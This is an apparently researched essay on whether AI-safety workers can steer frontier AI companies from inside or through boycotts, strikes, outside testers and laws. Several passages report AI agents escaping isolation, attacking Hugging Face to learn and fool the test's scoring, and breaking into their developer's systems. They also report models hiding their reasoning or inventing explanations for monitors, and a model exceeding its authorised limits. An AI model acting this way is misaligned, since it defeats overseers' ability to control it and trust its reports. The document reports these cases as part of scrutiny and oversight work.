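His posts also addressed the argument that AI will happen anyway. In the translation in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, he asks researchers whether they should keep their heads down for that reason or use the moment to demand different conditions. He thought that anyone who accepts the race and tries to solve alignment within it needs extraordinary confidence that no better course exists. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, because the attack on Hugging Face had made them more feasible, but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He acknowledged that his departure would not slow anyone down.

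Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly backed Coxon's account of the danger but had decided to stay. Marks, who was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, added that more senior employees are more concerned. Their support made it very hard to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled newcomer. It also showed that colleagues who chose to stay knew of the danger too.

Huamani says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Within a week, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" through independent evaluation, coordination between companies and international agreements. Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits* reports that Altman and Elon Musk backed parts of the essay and that Hassabis said it pointed to the right path. President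 Trump dismissed fears of catastrophe as overblown.

Timing and publicity helped one resignation have this effect, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). Many people had given similar warnings for years, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. By September 2026, the Hugging Face attack and a striking mathematical result from OpenAI had made the public much readier to listen. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal beforehand, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024 with similar fears, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert considers the chance of human extinction too low to be worth discussing, but he thinks Coxon acted sincerely and had no idea how far the posts would spread.

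Coxon may have influenced the timing of Amodei's essay more than its content. The essay came a few days after Coxon's posts and its language echoed the July letter, but Amodei had been writing about these dangers for years and had asked in June for the government to have the power to block model releases.

By November, Coxon was not sure he had made the right decision. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he said at an event at Stanford University that he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and that he didn't rule out going back. But his job at Anthropic was to help make models more powerful, so doing safety research there would have meant changing roles. He could have asked to do that, or left to do safety work elsewhere.

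### Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Christiano estimated the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These were rough statements of his beliefs, without a model behind them. He worries mainly that AI may soon do AI research without people. OpenAI had predicted this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. Once it happens, AI systems could build successors that are better at research, and six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. Companies also train their agents to maximize reward, which could teach the agents to resist control and hide what they have done.

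Coxon would probably agree with nearly all of that, but he and Christiano differ on what one company can do. Christiano believes that governments will have to coordinate in the end, but that a leading developer can reduce the risk considerably on its own and make coordination easier. He joined OpenAI because it might do this. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices, and asked people to judge the company by results they could check from outside.

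Christiano's formal powers are real but indirect. He may attend meetings of the company's own board but has no vote there, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The Safety and Security Committee, which Zico Kolter chairs, can halt a release, but one reader of Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* on LessWrong objected that most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because it happened during an internal test. The committee can also require other safety measures, but it is much less clear whether it could make OpenAI stop a training run.

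The appointment also meant the government lost some of Christiano's help with the work he was best placed to do. He remained a senior adviser at the government body that tests AI models, but would now stay out of all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI.

Other replies on LessWrong discussed how joining an AI company limited what Christiano could say. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, gave up membership of Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers, in protest at Christiano's influence there. The critic thought AI companies had captured much of the safety movement and that Christiano, by joining one, was in effect agreeing not to say so. Another reader thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to enter powerful institutions and talk sense to them, even if they could speak less freely, while others stayed independent. Readers also noted that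 Christiano had softened his wording because he was now a director, though one still found it stark compared with what he used to write. Others worried that he had never mentioned signing OpenAI's old agreement not to criticise it. He explained himself at length and said he owned no OpenAI shares.

Reuters reported that before the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. One would hope for this decision from a company with a strong safety committee, but a company might also make it without the committee's urging after a summer of break-ins. Nothing public shows whether Christiano had any part in it.

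### Other departures in 2026

Coxon's resignation was one of several that year. In February, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, where he had led research on safeguards, saying he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that she had once believed she could help the company "get ahead of the problems it would create". Altman had already said the advertisements would continue, and her essay did not change his mind.

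Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, announced in September that he had left Google DeepMind. He wanted companies to coordinate and end what he called a "manic race".

In October David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, explained his resignation in The Atlantic. According to Business Today, he argued that the company's culture was broken and that trial and error was no longer acceptable. He wanted safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power, and thought specific rules or new laws would not go deep enough. A company's culture is hard to change from outside, and it is hard to tell when it has changed. OpenAI said in November that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but it had many reasons to do so besides Robinson's essay.

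His comparison with aviation also shows what Robinson lacked. A pilot who reports a fault has procedures that protect her and an investigator outside the airline to hear her. Without these, Robinson had to write a magazine article.

### Whether insiders can steer a company

Some of the people who advise engineers never to work at a frontier AI company have considered this record carefully and doubt that insiders can change a company's direction. They argue that a newcomer would have to win influence in a company that has already chosen its course, keep her own views while doing so, then press everyone to act against their financial interests and withstand the backlash. Employees have limited goodwill to draw on, and the most reckless company sets the pace for the others anyway. These critics point out that many of OpenAI's safety-minded staff tried to change the company and eventually left.

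Superalignment fits this description closely. Anthropic's pause promise fits it in part, since competition eroded the promise even though sympathetic people ran the company. No single employee is publicly known to have slowed the development of superhuman AI from inside a company.

But that is a demanding test. Carlsmith helped write Claude's instructions, and safety staff gave rivals a policy to imitate. Changes like these affect how a model behaves or how carefully a company tests it, and they could matter a great deal if something nearly goes wrong. They don't address the concern of someone like Coxon, who objects to the speed.

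The advice is also about individuals, whereas large groups achieved the two clearest successes, at Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023. Coxon said at Stanford that companies give "lip service to slowing down" to prevent a mass exodus of employees. He meant it as an accusation, but if he is right, executives fear losing their staff. More than 1,300 people have signed a letter, but nobody knows how many of them would resign together over a particular training run. Until some say they would, executives can satisfy them with words.

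### Whether insiders can sound the alarm

Another reason to join is to be able to raise the alarm when it matters. The same advisers see three problems with this. Companies show their most sensitive work only to senior people, so a recruit may never learn what needs reporting. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because managers will then keep her away from important work even if the law stops them from firing her. And there may be no single moment of obvious danger, so evidence that alarms a researcher may not persuade a politician.

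Coxon doesn't fit the first point well. He had been at Anthropic for four months and revealed no secrets, yet his warning reached more people than any earlier one. His listeners had heard claims about AI and wanted to know whether insiders really believed them, and a fairly junior employee could answer that.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, which weakens the second point, but they confirmed a general opinion that many of their colleagues share. An employee who disclosed that a particular model had failed a safety test might be treated very differently.

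Anonymous sources can warn more than once. Axios drew on more than two dozen of them for a late November report, which was mostly about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* says some models had hidden how they reached their answers, or invented explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* adds that researchers and executives disagreed about whether to keep developing the most advanced models, and that some researchers wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it.

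This warning was more specific than Coxon's, although outsiders could not check who had given it or how typical the failures were. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act. Neither had seen anything that would force a company to stop, so the third problem remains. The attack on Hugging Face did make companies briefly stop training, and no insider had to reveal it. Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack, several days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

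### Why the public record misleads

If an employee persuades her managers to delay a model by a month, the company has little reason to announce it, and her contract may prevent her from doing so. If she fails and resigns, however, she might publish a letter. As defenders of staying often point out, public evidence therefore makes staying look less effective than it is.

But many people presumably argue for caution, lose, and stay without telling anyone, so the public does not see all the failures either. The possibility of hidden successes is a reason to be unsure about staying, but it would be a mistake to assume a particular number of them and count them in favor of staying.

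Resignations look more effective than they are because people remember the ones that were widely shared. Someone who joined a company planning to resign publicly would be more likely to end up like Hitzig than like Coxon. Hitzig wrote a good essay but didn't change any of the things she complained about.

A dramatic resignation also draws attention because of the work that came before it. Reporters listened to Coxon because he had spent three years training models at two of the leading companies, and his warning has to be weighed against whatever that work did to speed those companies up. Many critics who never joined had given the same warnings for years, with far less effect. That is a point in favour of having worked at the companies, but it doesn't show that he should have stayed. Zarkesh needed about three months outside Anthropic, and hundreds of conversations with people who didn't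 work there, before he was confident enough in his reservations to publish them.

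## What boycotts, strikes, outside testers and laws have changed

Staff have changed a few things from inside AI companies. The argument against refusal also claims that outsiders cannot achieve as much. Outsiders can withhold their money or work, inspect the companies' models, or persuade a government to act. Economists have worked out in some detail when withholding money succeeds.

### A model of boycotts and votes

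The economists Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, applied Hirschman's terms to companies that pollute. In their model, each company does harm h unless it pays a fixed cost d to clean up. Cleaning up benefits society overall if h is larger than d. Consumers and investors are partly selfish. Each gives other people's welfare a weight λ, from 0 (caring only about oneself) to 1 (caring about others as much as oneself).

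If some consumers boycott dirty companies, the price of dirty goods falls, which gives some companies a reason to clean up. But the lower price also leads selfish consumers to buy much of what the boycotters left.

Clean companies = vN − (d / t) × v(1 − v)

N is the number of companies, and d / t is how much more consumers would buy if the price fell by d. With invented values of 100 for N and 50 for d / t, a boycott by 20% of consumers makes 12 companies clean up, not 20. Divestment (selling shares in dirty companies) has the same problem because selfish investors buy the cheaper shares.

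Boycotters also pay more for clean goods, so only people with a fairly high λ join. If everyone's λ is below three-quarters of d / h, there is no boycott.

Voting needs much less goodwill. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a company bears only that fraction of the cost, so she votes to clean up if:

λ × [h − (1 − s)d] > s × d

For a very small shareholder, the right-hand side is almost zero, so she will vote for any clean-up that benefits society overall if she cares about other people even slightly. If most shareholders are like her, the company cleans up and selfish shareholders have to pay their share too.

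In 1984 the chemical company DuPont released a toxic substance into the Ohio River, at an estimated cost to society of $350 million, instead of spending $19 million to incinerate it. According to Broccardo and colleagues, incineration would have cost an investor with a typical $500,000 portfolio about 19 cents. The Bronfman family, which owned around 20% of DuPont, would have lost $3.8 million and so would have needed a λ of about 0.01 to vote for it. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision, but it shows why a large owner may be worse for the public than thousands of small ones. A boycott would have needed even more goodwill, since nobody with a λ below 0.04 would have joined.

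If most shareholders care only about themselves, voting achieves nothing and a boycott may achieve something.

### Who gets to vote at an AI company

The case for voting depends on ordinary shareholders being able to win a binding vote. At Anthropic they cannot, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect shareholders to press for costly reforms may write unequal voting rights into the company's charter.

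Anthropic's founders resemble the Bronfmans. They own about 10% of a company worth roughly $2 trillion when it listed, so a safety measure that cut its value by 1% would cost them about $2 billion in total. The trustees who elect most of the directors own no shares, so their s is zero. In the model, a trustee who cares at all about other people supports every measure that is worth its cost to society. The OpenAI Foundation also controls a board, but it has a large stake to lose. The loss would fall on its charitable work rather than on anyone's private fortune.

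The model also assumes that everyone knows the size of h and d. AI experts disagree enormously about the harm, as Evan Hubinger and Nathan Lambert do about the risk of human extinction. Nobody sells a device that makes superintelligence safe, whereas DuPont could have bought an incinerator. Shareholders who all cared about the public could still vote in opposite directions.

Founder control has one advantage in the model. A selfish bidder can buy a company that has cleaned up and make it dirty again, because each small shareholder gains by accepting the bid. Nobody can buy Anthropic against its founders' wishes, so their votes protect both its good and its bad decisions.

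### Workers who turn a company down

Broccardo and colleagues expect a worker boycott to be more effective than a consumer boycott when the workers have rare skills, because the company cannot easily attract replacements by raising pay. AI researchers have such skills.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He claims that once a few had named a practice, the other companies almost always became much more interested in it. If so, researchers can influence a company by refusing to join it and saying why. But these researchers had all accepted a job at a competitor, and Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that his recruitment improves the industry. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that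 candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

The model leaves out another effect of refusal, which is that a boycott can change what people care about. Its authors consider this omission the model's biggest limitation. The press covers a shareholder vote at most twice, but it can report on a boycott every time somebody famous joins. The evidence they review supports this. One study of 90 boycotts found that 24 achieved at least part of their aim, and later research suggests that boycotts work mostly by damaging a company's reputation rather than its sales. Divestment has a poorer record. Investors who sold their South African shares to protest apartheid had no measurable effect on the shares' prices.

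### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT, began early in 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes the founders as a loose coalition of activists and digital organisers. The founders also objected to immigration officers' use of OpenAI's technology. Townhall, a conservative site, quotes their aim to "make CEOs think twice before they get in bed with Trump".

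In an early count, about 17,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT or said they already had. OpenAI then agreed to supply the Pentagon, and Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that by 2 March the organisers were claiming more than 1.5 million people had taken action. In a later interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers put the number at 4.5 million.

These figures include more than cancelled subscriptions. The 1.5 million included people who had only shared the campaign's messages, and the later figure included people who had joined through social media. A commenter on the forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* noticed that the campaign's website offered several boxes to tick, only one of which said "I cancelled my subscription", and seemed to count anyone who ticked any of them.

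Data on app deletions and downloads provide better evidence. Over the weekend of the Pentagon deal, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate and downloads fell by 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. The organisers claim that deletions rose by almost 600%, about twice the increase the newsletter reports. Neither deletion figure measures how many people left, and deleting the app does not cancel a subscription.

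Even a boycott of the largest claimed size would not have threatened OpenAI. If all four and a half million people had cancelled a $20 monthly plan, the company would have lost about $1.1 billion a year, or roughly 2% of its annualised revenue in November. The true loss was almost certainly far smaller, because most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing. The same forum reader asked whether quitting the free version would hurt OpenAI. The company would save the money it spends answering her, though investors might worry if enough people left.

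Many campaigners urged people to switch to Claude, and The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Claude was gaining subscribers as ChatGPT lost them. This is a success for people who object to Brockman's donations, but those who want AI development to slow down have only moved their $20 from one frontier company to another.

OpenAI kept its Pentagon contract but within days tightened its wording on surveillance of Americans. The organisers say Altman told staff he had handled the deal badly. The campaign may have contributed to both, but so may OpenAI's employees, some of whom publicly sided with Anthropic. Judging by research on earlier boycotts, any effect the campaign had probably came more from embarrassment than from lost fees.

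### What the writers won

The Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, got more specific results in 2023. It had asked studios not to use AI to write scripts and not to train AI on its members' work. The studios first offered an annual meeting to discuss new technology. About 11,500 writers then went on strike and held up productions for nearly five months. According to LPM's *Writers union votes to ratify contract, ending one of Hollywood's longest strikes* (2023), 99% of voting members approved the resulting contract.

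Under that contract, a studio cannot treat AI as a writer or use its text to reduce a human writer's credit. The studio must tell a writer if any material it gives her was produced by AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot make her use it.

The union did not get its ban on training. It reserved the right to argue that studios had no permission to use its members' scripts this way, and returned to the subject in the next negotiations. The 2026 contract keeps the earlier protections and requires studios to give the union written notice if they license scripts for training AI, Screen Daily reports. The union can then ask to discuss the licence and payment for the writers, but it has no veto and no fee is guaranteed. The contract also doesn't stop AI companies from copying scripts without asking a studio for a licence.

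WGA members approved the 2026 contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA (2026). They did so without another strike, while the union's president was complaining that the industry was shrinking. The contract runs until May 2030, and the 2023 terms stand unless it changes them, according to the union's summary.

The writers succeeded because studios could not replace them quickly. The union had organised nearly everyone who could do the work, so the selfish buyers and workers who weaken a boycott in the economists' model had little chance to step in. The writers' gains are also harder to undo than most of what staff have won inside AI companies. Anthropic could rewrite its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its policy, but a studio that wants to drop the writers' protections must get the union's agreement or wait until 2030 and risk another strike.

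### A data centre in Tucson

Local communities can refuse data centres land, water and permits. In Tucson, Arizona, many people opposed Project Blue, a $3.6 billion complex of data centres that Beale Infrastructure wanted to build just outside the city. They objected mainly to how much water and electricity it would use in a desert. Beale wanted the city to annex the site, which would have given the complex access to city water. In August 2025, after crowded public meetings, the council voted 7–0 to reject the plan.

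Beale kept the site but decided to build under the county's authority instead, and switched the design to air cooling. That December, the state's utility regulator approved a contract to supply the power. The opponents therefore got much of what they wanted on water but much less on electricity, since air cooling usually uses more power.

A town council can reject a project without waiting for other councils to join it, whereas a lone engineer or subscriber who refuses will fail unless others refuse too. Through the council, residents can also demand a different design or a better deal for the town. But the council has no authority outside the town, and when Tucson's council said no, the developer did not even have to change sites.

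### What outsiders saw after the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could examine.

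| Open to the investigators | Closed to them, or outside the agreed scope |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | The main model, which OpenAI had shut down and said its own researchers could not use either |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | OpenAI's computer systems, except through data the company handed over |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How training had produced the behaviour |
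| Events from 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
| The agents' instructions and the design of the test | Whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate |

The investigators learned details that no outsider could have guessed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to message one another, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it.

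OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, with about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice and gave them many more transcripts. On the third visit, they discovered that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' plan was the name of an agent. Without the extra visits, the published report might well have included this mistake.

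OpenAI kept control of what the public would read. It chose the dates under investigation, could remove any non-public information apart from an outline of the terms, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

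METR also admits it worried that companies might be less willing to invite outsiders after the next incident if they disliked its report, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Employees who want to keep their influence face much the same pressure to avoid displeasing companies, so working for a separate organisation did not completely remove it.

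OpenAI released its own findings on the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR had not seen them beforehand and had no mandate to check them. A commenter on METR's LessWrong post, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American crash investigators have, and a law requiring it after serious incidents if companies refused to grant it. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

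### Evaluators with permanent access

Until recently, outside testers usually got a short time with a model before its release and little information about how the company made it. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception and similar dangers, noted in May that companies gave this access voluntarily.

In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would have roughly the same access as an employee. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Amodei thinks they should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine a model's alignment during training. METR could do hardly any of this at OpenAI. Altman said OpenAI would also adopt the idea. By November, Anthropic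 had begun working with evaluators.

Access during training matters because an evaluator who arrives shortly before a launch would be too late to prevent something like the Hugging Face attack. But the companies control this access. Anthropic offered it voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it, and an evaluator who sees a dangerous training run has no power to stop it. The value of this access will depend largely on whether evaluators can report a worrying discovery to the public or a regulator, or only to the company's managers.

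Amodei now proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law. A law would be better than his own promise because future managers could not cancel it when they were losing to a competitor.

### Audits by law and by promise

Companies have already had a good deal of influence over what such laws require. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting several, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

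The following year Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but legislators removed an audit requirement before passing it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after securing changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first offence from $10 million to $1 million. Technology companies had lobbied against the stronger version. Lobbying may not explain every change, since Newsom and Hochul may have had their own reasons for wanting weaker rules, but the companies avoided the audits that SB 1047 would have required.

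Illinois's SB 315 requires audits. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that found its audit embarrassing could leave, while it would still be bound by a legal duty.

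The accord covers the whole country. A state law formally applies only in one state, but it can have influence far beyond that state's borders, because a company is unlikely to train one model for Illinois and another for everyone else. Companies therefore have a strong reason to want a national law that overrides state laws.

Anthropic drafted such a bill, which leaked in autumn 2026. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the draft had some good provisions but would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin included it in his complaints about the company. In November, Amodei published five principles for legislation, which include audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Zvi reports that Amodei now opposes overriding state law broadly. Public criticism from outside the company may have helped change his mind, though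 he does not appear to have credited anyone with doing so.

A company audited against its own safety policy can pass by weakening the policy. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, for example, an auditor checking whether it followed its policy could no longer have reported a failure to pause as a violation.

### Tools that the large firms do not control

In *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*, the technology writer Anil Dash (2026) thinks users can reduce AI companies' power by changing how they reach AI. He wants people to use chat programs and coding tools that belong to a community of developers instead of an AI company. These tools should be able to send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best, so users can leave one company without learning a new program. More and more requests would then go to free models.

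In June 2026 Dash rated progress on the first two steps as good. Mature open tools existed in almost every category, and businesses were already demanding the ability to switch models. He was less satisfied with the free models, which he estimated were about six months behind the best commercial ones (Epoch AI's figure is four months). He said most people would still find them too awkward to use.

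Being able to switch could let customers put pressure on a company by leaving. A company that can lose its customers overnight has to keep its prices down and cannot easily trap them with features that work nowhere else. However, a user whose open tool sends her question to Claude is still paying Anthropic, and her question runs in a cloud company's data centre. If she switched to a free model, which Dash expects to cost little more than running a few servers, she would still depend on the companies that train most of the strong free models, and on Nvidia for chips.

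Dash's proposal also offers little to people who object to AI itself. He admits that most people think he is crazy to hope that angry critics might accept a well-made alternative. He would like the open tools to respect people's consent. That could satisfy an artist whose main complaint is theft, if someone trains a good model only on work that its creators have agreed to share. But a researcher who fears human extinction would probably be more worried if a powerful model were free for anyone to run.

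### Who had to use or study AI

The writers won their contract, and Tucson's residents won their vote, without needing to use AI. They had influence because other people needed the writers' scripts or the Tucson council's permission. A boycott is slightly different because only people who have paid for ChatGPT can cancel it, though the campaign did not need them to remain customers.

The investigation at OpenAI depended on people willing to use AI. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the three investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read and summarise them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR found that the summaries contained mistakes and sometimes described the attackers too favourably, and could not rule out that they were deliberately misleading. A researcher who refused to use AI would have avoided this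 problem, but could have read only a tiny part of the evidence in six days.

METR also benefited from a former insider, Paul Christiano. It began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit he founded after leaving OpenAI. Dash's plan needs developers who know the technology well and users willing to try the results.

Regulating AI takes both people who refuse to use it and people who engage with it. A voter can ask for compulsory audits without ever using a chatbot, but the auditors have to run the models and understand how companies train them. They do not have to work for an AI company, and the public may trust them more if they have never owned shares in one.

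A safety researcher who refuses to use AI models gives up most of her ability to test them, but a novelist who refuses gives up very little, because she can still cite METR's findings when she writes to her senator. METR also depends on people like her to press for legislation, because only a law could give it the power to make OpenAI let its investigators in.
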